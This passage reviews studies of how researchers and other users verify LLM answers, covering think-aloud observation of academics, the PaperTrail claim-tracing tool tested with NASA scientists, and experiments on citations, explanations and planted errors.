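People may check answers more than usual if they know a study is about checking. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, reduced this problem by telling their 16 participants, all academic researchers, only that the study was about looking for information with LLMs. Afterwards, they explained their interest in checking.

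Each participant proposed two or three tasks they already planned to do with an LLM for their own research. The tasks could not involve programming, translation or creative writing, where there may be no facts to check. Participants then worked for 30 minutes with a tool of their choice, while a researcher watched their screen over Zoom and listened to them think aloud. A 15-minute interview followed. Three people did two tasks, for a total of 19.

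Visani Scozzi and colleagues identified seven factors that influenced whether participants checked an answer: the type of task, how important they thought checking was, the benefits and drawbacks of checking, how accurate the answer seemed, their trust in the tool, how relevant the answer seemed, and whether the conversation was consistent. Checking differed noticeably between types of task.

| Task | Number | What participants tended to do |
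|---|---|---|
| Finding literature | 4 | Checked whether sources were relevant and credible |
| Getting research ideas | 3 | Judged the ideas, but two of the three did not check the sources |
| Answering a question | 5 | Often left the sources for later |
| Summarising a paper | 4 | Checked some points in papers they knew, often accepted summaries of papers they didn't |
| Finding a method | 3 | Relied on what they knew and put off checking until they tried the steps |

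One participant who wanted ideas for a research proposal said, "It's the idea that counts". A bad idea does little harm if the researcher drops it the next day, but a false reference in a literature review can end up in print.

### Why watch people instead of asking them

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. Ryser and colleagues found that 38% of respondents said they always checked what an LLM told them, 51% selectively and 11% never. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 people in a sample of about 1,000 said they always checked. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults and found that about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking did it at least sometimes. The samples differed, and respondents may also have counted different things as checking, from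 a quick web search to reading the original paper.

Recorded behaviour can be quite different. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students seldom used the references. Their click rate was highest in ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet they still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. Visani Scozzi and colleagues' participants had more reason to check, because they needed their answers for a thesis or a paper, while the students had no use for answers about such things as why leaves change colour.

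Watching people also shows whether their checks worked, but it is much worse at revealing the checks they skipped. People often accept a sentence without thinking about it, so they have nothing to say aloud, and the paper acknowledges that most quick decisions not to check could not be observed. The participants also knew that somebody was watching, even if they did not know why. Both problems make the participants look more careful than they probably are.

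The sample was narrow. According to the table of participants, 11 were PhD students and five were postdoctoral researchers, and ten of the 16 had worked on their topic for a year or less. They worked in fields such as management, law and data visualisation, and none were natural scientists. A chemist, for example, might check a figure differently, by comparing it with her own measurements.

Eleven of the 16 researchers used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The participants' experience is therefore a poor guide to how often current tools invent references, but their reasons for checking answers are less likely to have changed.

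*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study of 15 participants, including an astrophysicist, a neuroscientist and a climate scientist. The researchers also had participants think aloud, but chose the tasks and most of the tools for them. They found that participants easily lost trust in the tools, and that the answers' confident tone made it harder to tell which needed the most scrutiny.

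### Errors that people noticed and accepted

Six participants pointed out a mistake and carried on without checking further. A PhD student in data visualisation noticed that a summary of a paper named the wrong model, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V. She said it "kind of doesn't matter", because the two were the same for her purposes. But when the same summary mentioned "prior research", she wanted to know where the data came from, because her task was to understand the dataset.

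Someone following the checking formula would behave this way, since the wrong name could do her almost no harm. But a small error is also evidence about the rest of the summary, and someone who considers only the harm it does will underestimate the chance of others. She caught this one because she had already looked at the paper, and a tool that gets a model's name wrong may also have made mistakes she could not recognise.

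The student said she was stricter about core tasks such as writing than about side tasks. Others distinguished between research and everyday life. A games researcher said nobody should treat an answer as unquestionably true, because it was only "one nugget of a wider process".

### Prior knowledge as a warning and as a substitute

All 16 participants compared answers with what they already knew, which sometimes led them to check an answer. The data visualisation student and the games researcher both went back to a source because they suspected that the LLM had credited a claim to the wrong people. The student also noticed that a list of deceptive practices was one item short because the LLM had merged two of them. A management student grew suspicious of a summary because "it doesn't use the language the authors used".

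In other cases, researchers relied on what they already knew instead of checking. Another management student, exploring ideas about race and feminist movements, received the suggestion "intersectionality". She knew the concept and the scholar behind it, Kimberlé Crenshaw, so she accepted the answer and planned to consult a digital library later. That was reasonable for a well-known concept, but a familiar name shows only that the topic is right. An LLM can still attach a false claim to a real scholar.

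The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests this danger is real. When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it and less likely to find the right answer. But participants rated their own familiarity, and the questions were general knowledge, so someone who has studied a subject for years may do better.

Not knowing a subject didn't have a consistent effect on checking either. One participant, who knew little about evaluating participatory projects, was cautious at first and turned from the explanation to its sources. Later she came across the term "participatory impact", which she said she had never heard of, and accepted it as useful without checking. A psychologist admitted accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects if they sounded plausible. Four other participants insisted that checking was essential however well they knew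 the topic.

People who don't know much about a subject may have to judge an answer by its appearance. One health services researcher liked seeing references in academic format, but the management student who accepted "intersectionality" had come across "phantom references" before and was wary of them. Three participants noticed that a long answer cited no more than five sources in the text but had a much longer reference list, with 33 entries in one case. Two became suspicious and went through the list. The third, who had uploaded the paper she was using, did not.

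### One good quotation, then two unchecked

Nine participants said outright that they did not trust LLMs, but they used these tools because they found them useful. Distrust and use are compatible because a person can use a tool to find leads without believing what it says about them.

Surveys and recorded behaviour give different pictures of how closely trust and checking are related. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trusted the answers and whether they double-checked them before acting. The correlation was 0.01. Yazan and colleagues recorded the pages people opened and found that those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI source for every question, and 63 never opened one. The recorded pages are stronger evidence than Pyae's survey, which used one question to measure trust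 and one to measure checking. But Pyae asked about checking before acting, when even a trusting user has good reason to check.

Trust can also change within a few minutes. A data scientist was summarising a paper with ChatGPT, which gave her a series of quotations. She accepted the first. She looked up the second because ChatGPT had misquoted sources to her before, and found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph. She decided the quotation was correct after all, and accepted the next two without looking them up.

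One successful check is weak evidence that the other quotations are correct. Suppose a tool gets one quotation in five wrong, and the errors are independent. A single check would still find a correct quotation 80% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the three unchecked quotations was wrong would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Her check was also less reassuring than she thought. If ChatGPT had joined parts of two separate sentences, the quotation was not exact, and she could have taken that as a reason to check the others.

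### The illusion of relevance

A true answer can seem relevant without answering the question, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues call the illusion of relevance. The LLMs often began by restating the participant's request, which gave the impression that the rest would address it. The titles of the sources also seemed relevant. One postdoctoral researcher asked about people with a particular impairment, and the answer named it at the top but then presented results for blind people. A management student found that an LLM had apparently picked a paper because it contained a word from her prompt. The title looked relevant, so she had to open the paper to find out that it did not help.

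Participants often blamed themselves first. A researcher in human-computer interaction wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects, and noticed that none of the papers in the second answer was about storytelling. He went back to his first prompt, saw that he had also written "narratives", and wondered whether that had caused the problem. Only then did he reread the first answer, which mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph but included no papers on it either.

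Some participants had habits to avoid this. One skipped the first paragraph of every answer, and two started new chats so that earlier requests would not confuse the LLM. These habits take little effort, but people develop them only after they have been misled by an answer.

### How the checks failed

The simplest check was to ask the LLM for its sources. A law student typed "give me the list of some accurate and reliable resources", and a journalism researcher asked for verifiable sources because he could not tell a fabricated answer from a credible one. This check can fail when few sources exist. The researcher who had asked about a particular impairment was working in a new area with few relevant papers. She asked three times and received invented references in perfect academic style, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant.

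Many users who want a source have to ask for one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 chatbot answers that users had replied to in real conversations. Almost 32% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw on screen, so the true gap is probably smaller.

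Opening a link was more informative, but some links led to a missing page or the wrong one. Someone who checks only that a link works can also accept an invented reference. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. It gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of an article, for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on depression but 28% and 29% of those on two less familiar disorders, so researchers may need to check most carefully when they work in a new area.

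Participants also judged whether a source had enough authority. They rejected blogs and Wikipedia, and one postdoctoral researcher looked up an author's publications and affiliation in a computer science directory. They couldn't judge authority inside the LLM tool, which often left out the publisher. The researcher looking for storytelling papers rejected one because he guessed from its journal's name that the journal was not highly ranked. This shortened his list quickly but didn't test the paper's quality, since he had not read it.

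The same researcher made a more instructive mistake while using ConsensusGPT, a version of ChatGPT connected to Consensus, a search service for academic papers. ConsensusGPT correctly described one paper as a study, but when he opened the link, the Consensus website wrongly labelled it a "systematic review". He distrusted the chatbot and believed the website, so he discarded the paper because he did not want systematic reviews. Checking had led him to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and he was unlikely to discover the error later because he had no reason to return to the paper.

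Searching a paper for the LLM's exact words often failed because the LLM had rephrased the paper's wording. The data scientist with the quotations searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and got no results, then removed "theory" and found the passage. If she had stopped after the first search, she might have concluded that ChatGPT had made up the idea. The search was easier for a participant whose tool gave the page number of a quotation.

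Some people compared answers from different LLMs. The law student put his question to both ChatGPT and Gemini and was pleased to find "some common answer". In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tool answered more accurately overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right and undetectable when it had been wrong. A second AI tool may therefore be better at reassuring people about correct answers than at exposing false ones. Neither of the two Gemini users in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study tried its built-in double-check function.

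A finance student checked a formula by asking ChatGPT for a worked example and then calculating the values himself in a programming environment, because he didn't trust its arithmetic. When another explanation seemed to him "just words without any meaning", he said he would have to ask his professor, and turned to Google in the meantime. A professor could have asked him what he hadn't understood.

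### Checking at every stage

*From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) shows how such checks add up over a whole literature review. The team, from the University of Notre Dame and IBM Research, interviewed eight researchers who used LLMs in their writing. Four were computer scientists, two were biologists, and the others worked in English and political science.

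The researchers described a cycle. An LLM suggests papers, and the researcher confirms that they exist and are relevant. The LLM summarises the papers, and the researcher compares the summaries with the originals. Then the LLM drafts or polishes a paragraph, and the researcher checks that the meaning hasn't changed. Different tools suit different stages, so people move text between them. One biologist pasted titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers were real, and said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

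The interviewees sound stricter about checking than the researchers Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched. They may well be stricter, since they were talking about literature reviews, and the observed researchers also checked most carefully when looking for literature. But the interviewees were describing their own habits. Neither study compared the time spent checking with the time the LLM saved, so we can't tell whether the LLM helped the researchers finish sooner.

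Interviewees said that when an LLM polished a paragraph, it could move a citation from one claim to another or slightly change a claim's meaning. A reference that a researcher had checked against the original sentence would then no longer support the new one. Several also split their work among separate chats so that old text would not affect new answers, and had no record of which statements they had checked.

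### Is it sensible to check later?

Six of the 16 observed participants put off checking until they needed the material for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. The law student said he would check anything he planned to use, because he would not report something he was unsure of.

Waiting to check claims until they are used can save a lot of work. Suppose a PhD student collects 40 claims that each take five minutes to check, then uses eight in her thesis. Checking all the claims would take 200 minutes, and checking only the eight would take 40. If an LLM is going to polish her text, she will have to check the final version anyway. But if she forgets a quarter of the later checks, her thesis will contain two unchecked claims.

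Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that the time for checking "may never come", though they did not follow their participants to find out. Some researchers publish papers without making even the easiest check, which is whether a cited paper exists. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Most papers have no such reference, but looking up a title takes only a minute. Researchers probably skip more often the much longer check of whether a real paper supports a claim.

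An author can't count on someone else to find the error either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, traced biology preprints (papers posted before journal review) to their published versions, where about 85% of the non-existent references remained. Such references were more common in papers by small teams and by people who had published little, a group that includes many PhD students. The data can't show whether these authors had meant to check later or had never thought to check.

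Waiting to check a claim is also a poor strategy when the claim influences what the researcher does next. A false statement about earlier work may lead her to choose the wrong question, and if she checks the statement only when she writes the paper, she will already have spent months on that question. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also cite earlier psychological research showing that people continue to be influenced by information they first believed, even after learning that it is wrong. A researcher who checks only what she uses will also never check her reasons for discarding something, as with the paper labelled a systematic review.

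Researchers can reasonably leave loose ideas and possible leads unchecked for a while, but not a claim that decides the direction of a project. A factory operator usually acts on an answer within minutes, so a later check may come too late to help. Researchers who postpone checks need to remember which ones remain. Nogueira and colleagues propose a tool that would record a researcher's edits and warn when a revision changed the meaning of a claim or moved its citation, but they have not yet built it.

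## NASA researchers and a tool that shows the evidence for each claim

PaperTrail already exists, unlike the tool that Nogueira and colleagues proposed. It traces each claim in an LLM's answer back to the papers behind it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared the tool with ordinary source links in an experiment with 26 NASA scientists and engineers. Participants trusted the LLM less when they used PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of the LLM's writing as they did with source links.

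A companion study suggests why researchers might need more than links. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten experts at NASA's Langley Research Center judged an LLM's answers about papers they had written. Without help, all ten noticed that the LLM had misinterpreted something, but only one noticed invented citation details, and only because the LLM had got that expert's name wrong. With a checklist of possible errors, eight found such details. The LLM was Mixtral 8x7B, an old model, so these mistakes may be rarer now. But the experts also pointed out that someone who hasn't read a paper closely can't tell when an answer has ignored an important part of it, and newer models don't remove that problem.

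### Matching claims to papers

PaperTrail processes the papers before anyone asks a question. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads each paragraph and lists its claims. Each claim should make a single assertion that a reader can check and understand on its own. A sentence that gives both the crew size and the cost of a Mars base becomes two claims. For each claim, the software then stores similar sentences as evidence.

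Gemini answers the user's question with the complete papers in its prompt, so the tool has no RAG search step. Further calls to Gemini split the answer into claims, select the claims in the papers that are relevant to the question, and match each claim in the answer with any equivalent claim from the papers. The unmatched claims show where the answer may be unsupported and what it left out of the papers' relevant claims.

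Claims from the papers appear beside the answer, on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it doesn't. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. Users can click a claim in the answer to find the matching claim from a paper and read the evidence. The red cards are the most unusual feature because they show what the answer left out, which users can rarely discover by opening a citation.

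The other interface, the baseline, had the same layout and chat, but it linked whole sentences in the answer to passages in the papers. Users clicked a sentence to read the passage, then decided for themselves whether it supported the sentence. The interface did not flag omissions.

### Errors in the checking tool

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well PaperTrail extracts claims, using two existing collections of scientific text. In 50 biomedical abstracts, it found 88% of the claims that human readers had marked. In 50 paragraphs from the other collection, it found 62% of the listed claims, but an older LLM had written that list, so some of the mismatch may come from flaws in the list. Of the claims PaperTrail extracted, 63% from the abstracts and 69% from the paragraphs matched a marked or listed claim. These percentages probably understate its accuracy, because the human readers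 had marked whole sentences, which PaperTrail often splits into several claims, and because the researchers read the unmatched claims and found most of them valid.

When PaperTrail fails to extract a claim from a paper, it can make a correct claim in an answer look unsupported or fail to flag an omission. If its list contains 88% of the claims in the papers and an answer makes ten correct claims, on average about one of the ten will look unsupported because it has no match in the list. If the answer leaves that claim out, no red card will appear. The researchers acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether a warning reflects an error by the LLM or a gap in the list.

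The researchers didn't score the later step of pairing the claims, although the warnings depend on it. PaperTrail also checks the evidence in an answer by measuring how similar it is to evidence from the papers, using a cut-off the researchers chose after trying five examples. Similarity is a weak test of details because two sentences that differ only in a number can have nearly identical vectors.

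### Two drafts about Mars

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers from several NASA centres. Of the 26 whose results they analysed, most had six to 20 years of professional experience, and 21 used LLMs at least weekly. The participants worked in fields such as chemistry, physics and aerospace, but the researchers had turned away anyone who knew the four chosen papers well.

All four papers were about missions to Mars. One presented a method for choosing landing sites and routes, another a base for 50 people, and a third a settlement of 36 people in two villages. The fourth examined how the economics of a mission change as the crew grows from four to 63.

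Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written. The first compared the four papers, as a literature review might. The second defended one of the papers against likely criticism from reviewers, as if the participant had written it. Everyone did the tasks in this order and used a different interface for each, but the order of the interfaces was random. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task. Participants could type questions to the LLM or choose from a list of prepared questions, whose answers appeared immediately.

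The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the tools, some had entered gibberish, and others wrote that slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which reduces the risk of favoring their hypothesis. But a person who accepts a draft within minutes and checks nothing may be showing the overreliance that PaperTrail is meant to reduce. The remaining 26 participants were probably more diligent than the full group.

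### Less trust, but no more editing

After each task, participants rated their trust in the LLM, their confidence in their edited text, the interface's usability and their workload. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interfaces had no effect.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
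| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Clicks on source or claim features | 8.26 | 12.47 | .137 |
| Messages to the LLM | 3.67 | 4.08 | .438 |

Trust fell by about half a point, while reliance hardly changed. PaperTrail may still have affected editing. Reliance varied so much from person to person that the results are compatible with a true change of about 0.1 in either direction, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads.

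With source links, people who trusted the LLM more also kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, there was almost no correlation (0.06). Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the claim-by-claim evidence may have made people's reliance on the text depend less on their general trust in LLMs, but correlations from 26 people are imprecise. The true value could be from about 0.2 to 0.8 with source links and from about −0.3 to 0.4 with PaperTrail, so the ranges overlap. The researchers also calculated more than 100 correlations, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if nothing were related.

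### Counting changed words

The researchers calculated reliance from the number of words each participant changed:

reliance = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text

An edit is the addition, removal or replacement of one word, and the software finds the fewest edits needed to turn the draft into the final text. It first removes common words such as "the", but not negations such as "not", and reduces the remaining words to their basic forms, so "supports" and "supported" count as the same word. A score of 1 means that the participant's final text matches the draft after this processing.

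In an invented example, a draft reads "The Mars base supports 50 crew members and costs 12 billion dollars", but the correct crew size is 36. Ten words remain after the software removes "the" and "and". A participant who checks the paper and changes 50 to 36 makes one edit and scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Another participant, who only dislikes the style, writes "The Mars base houses 50 astronauts and costs 12 billion dollars". He replaces two words and removes one, so he scores 0.7, even though he leaves the error in. By this measure, the participant who corrected the error relied on the LLM more than the one who missed it.

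Useful corrections can barely change the score for a whole draft. If the software removes the common words from a 300-word draft and 180 remain, someone who corrects only three wrong figures scores 0.98. So PaperTrail could have helped people correct several serious errors without noticeably changing the average score.

A high score can also be justified. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing scores 1, the same as someone who never read the draft. One participant made no edits but asked the LLM questions to test the accuracy of its responses. The researchers add that people may have left a passage alone because they trusted PaperTrail to warn them about errors. They didn't assess the quality of the edited texts or report how many errors the drafts contained, so it's unclear how much editing the drafts needed.

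Other studies of AI-assisted writing have the same difficulty. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely 47 people's writing about a short story resembled an AI suggestion. The suggestions were deliberately error-free, so a close resemblance showed that people had adopted the AI's text but not that they had overrelied on it. They also argue that no single measure is enough, because a suggestion can affect wording, structure and tone separately. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners writing audio descriptions of videos deleted and rewrote less when the AI draft was better, but they could still miss subtle inaccuracies. Light editing can therefore indicate a good draft, a careless editor or both.

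How much authors edit AI-generated scientific text also depends on their writing expertise, according to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025). The PaperTrail experiment handles these differences between writers well, because each participant used both interfaces and the researchers compared each person's results across the two.

### Why trust may have fallen

The researchers didn't measure how often the LLM was right, so the lower trust ratings may not reflect healthy scepticism. If its answers were mostly correct, participants may have trusted it too little.

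PaperTrail's display may have made good answers look bad. The LLM's instructions limited each answer to 300 words, while the four papers were 11 to 16 pages long. An answer that short has to leave out some relevant claims, and PaperTrail showed each omitted claim on a red card. Some omissions matter, as when an answer about a method's limitations misses the main one, but others are just the result of summarising.

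By contrast, in a study of AI-assisted storytelling about climate by Xu et al. (2026), simple signs of whether statements could be verified increased people's trust, and people also viewed the sources more often. Perhaps indicators that mostly confirm an answer raise trust while a list of its omissions lowers it, though the tasks and designs differed in many other ways.

Irritation with the interface could be part of the explanation too. The researchers asked people to rate the LLM, not the interface, but concede that participants may not have separated the two. The ratings suggest they didn't. People who found an interface more usable also trusted the LLM more (the correlation was 0.74 for source links and 0.73 for PaperTrail), and PaperTrail's usability rating was 0.57 points lower. If some of the lost trust was annoyance with a cluttered screen, there is less reason to expect people would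 have edited the draft more.

### Why doubts may not have led to edits

Even if participants did become more sceptical of the LLM, they had little time to act on their scepticism. Over half mentioned time constraints, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The four papers totalled at least 44 pages, so reading them all in 20 minutes would have allowed less than half a minute per page and left no time to edit.

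PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to respond to a typed question, mainly because the calls to Gemini had to run one after another. Someone who typed four questions would have spent six of the 20 minutes waiting. Participants could avoid the delay by choosing prepared questions, and one said they could not have done the task without these questions. But a prepared question may not address the sentence a user doubts.

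Research on time limits makes this explanation more plausible. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people generally evaluated and understood information better when they had enough time. When time was short, those who could use an LLM from the start wrote better essays than those who had to start without one. Relying on the draft may therefore have been a sensible use of 20 minutes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also cautions that its experiment's 15-minute limit may have led people to accept plausible answers quickly.

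Clutter made checking harder. One participant, working on a small laptop, found the screen cluttered, and the nested windows could show only a line or two of text at a time. People clicked more with PaperTrail on average, but the difference could be due to chance. They may have clicked to check a claim or to work out what a card meant. All were using PaperTrail for the first time, so some of the trouble might have gone away with practice.

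The study also used unfamiliar papers to avoid giving some participants an advantage, but this made checking harder. The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched could compare an answer with what they already knew about their own research, while an engineer who knows nothing about the economics of Mars settlements has to look everything up. One participant suggested letting people read the papers beforehand or bring four they already knew.

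Errors also had no practical consequences, since nobody would publish the drafts or use them to build a Mars base. One participant didn't believe that all of the LLM's output was accurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". Ryser and colleagues found that people often skipped checks on information that did not matter to them personally. PaperTrail may have made errors seem more likely, but by the checking formula, that gives users little extra reason to check when an error would do them almost no harm.

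Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that PaperTrail may have made some people rely on the draft more and others less, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. Reliance scores varied more with PaperTrail than with source links, which is weak evidence for this idea. They add that participants never learned whether their edits had improved the text, so they could not find out when their doubts were worth acting on.

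Low stakes and lack of time seem to be the strongest explanations, because together they would have discouraged careful editing even with a fast, tidy tool. But time, stakes and familiarity were much the same for both interfaces, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Planted errors and real deadlines

Researchers could learn more by putting known errors in the drafts. Suppose a draft makes 40 claims, eight of them false. With source links, a participant changes three false claims and ten true ones. With PaperTrail, she changes six false claims and two true ones. Her reliance score would probably be higher with PaperTrail because she changed eight claims instead of 13, even though she left only two errors in the text instead of five. Other experiments, such as *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), do examine missed errors.

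The planted errors should include some that PaperTrail fails to mark, and the draft should include some true claims that it wrongly marks. If PaperTrail users caught more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones than people with source links did, they would have shifted some of their reliance from the LLM to the checking tool. It would also help to log following a link that the LLM supplied separately from searching the internet independently, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* does, because this is more informative about checking than a total click count.

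A real deadline would change the stakes as well as the time available. A scientist with a grant proposal due on Friday may have only 20 minutes for a paragraph, but she knows the subject, and a false claim could lose her the grant. She might check more carefully than the participants did, or she might send the paragraph off unread. To find out, researchers could randomly assign either PaperTrail or source links to each section of a proposal, over enough weeks for people to get used to both. Experts who didn't know which tool the scientist had used could then count the remaining errors. The researchers would need to rely on the LLM's own mistakes, or reveal any planted ones before she submitted the proposal.

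## Which aids help people find errors: citations, passages and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, did plant errors, so they could count the ones people missed. They asked people to judge facts that an LLM had extracted from articles. Each person had one of three checking aids: the full article as a PDF, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an LLM's explanation of the answer.

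The 162 participants were US adults from Prolific, 54 for each aid. They judged five answers about each of three articles on threatened animals from *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the general public. The answers covered where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the main finding was, and what the article recommended. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The LLM, a small open model called GPT-OSS 20B, had made no mistakes, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong answers too. For a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, one wrong answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada.

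| | Complete article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Irons and colleagues plot the missed errors without printing the percentages, but the other averages give a good estimate. If r is the share of right answers that people accepted and m the share of wrong ones, then

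answers accepted = 0.7r + 0.3m

correct judgements = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

m = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the LLM explanation, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%.

The three groups' overall accuracy differed by only five percentage points, which could be due to chance. A person who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, and people with the LLM explanation came fairly close to accepting everything. They rejected almost no right answers and missed more than half of the errors. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy and time would have picked the LLM explanation, which was the worst aid for finding errors.

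### Why the paragraphs worked better than the explanation

The researchers chose the paragraphs with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query was the answer plus the name of the field, such as "Main finding". One wrong answer about the capercaillie was that feeding its predators had cut predator sightings by 70%. A search for those words would probably bring up the paragraphs about feeding, where the article reports that nest predation fell from 53% to 22%, so a reader could see that the figures didn't match. The paragraphs were also the article's own words, so nobody had written them to support the answer.

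The explanation supported the answer because the researchers' prompt told the LLM to justify it, though the LLM sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. The researchers kept those explanations. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so the experiment shows what happens when people mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. An LLM told to look for mistakes might well have done better. People in this group also couldn't open the article, so they had nothing to compare the explanation with.

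Trust in the AI that had supplied the answers rose among people given the explanation, but they didn't trust the explanation any more than the other groups trusted the paragraphs or the article. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that help with gathering information tends to improve people's work, while help with the decision makes them less attentive and worse at catching failures.

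The paragraphs could also leave out information people needed to check an answer. A list of threats, for example, may draw on several parts of an article, and three paragraphs can miss one. For short answers, such as a location, accuracy hardly depended on the aid. For lists and summaries, people with the complete article did better than those with the explanation. They also did better than those with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. People with the paragraphs seem to have rejected answers they couldn't confirm, which would explain why they turned down 16% of the correct ones. Letting people open complete documents, as the detergent-factory manager wanted, would help with this.

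For every 100 answers, reading the paragraphs took roughly 13 minutes longer than reading the explanations. People who read the paragraphs caught about 12 more of the 30 errors but also rejected ten more correct answers. The extra time and wrong rejections are worthwhile if a missed error would ruin a batch, but not if it would do little harm.

These figures describe only people who used their aid, which many people would not do in practice. The researchers discarded results for any article where a participant had not opened the PDF, or had opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers.

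### Citations that few people look at

Many tools show only a numbered citation, which takes even more effort to use because the reader has to open it and find the relevant passage. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether such citations change people's trust. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, who each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The software randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Some saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others saw citations picked at random from those shown to earlier participants.

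Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by only about 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

The gap between relevant and random citations is odd, because participants could discover that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address, and they did this for fewer than 10% of answers with citations. When they did look at a random citation, they still rated the answer 7.6 on average. These ratings were too high, and the checks too rare, to produce the gap. Part of it probably comes from chance differences between the people in each group. The statistical model treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which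 makes such differences look like real effects. The overall increase from citations is less certain for the same reason.

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted an answer less when they had checked a citation. "Checking" meant uncovering the address, not opening the page. Participants chose when to check, so the experiment can't show that checking lowered their trust. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check it, and the researchers treat checking as a sign of low trust. Their data fit this explanation, because ratings of later answers did not fall after someone had looked at a citation, even a random one. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to randomly choose which answers people must check.

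### Sources and explanations in the same experiment

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured what people did with an answer as well as how they felt about it. They gave 308 US adults from Prolific eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw replies from a fictional LLM called Theta, which the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Each participant saw some replies with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants were not supposed to do their own web searches.

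In this experiment, an explanation was a paragraph of supporting detail, like those chatbots add without being asked, rather than an account of how the LLM arrived at its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
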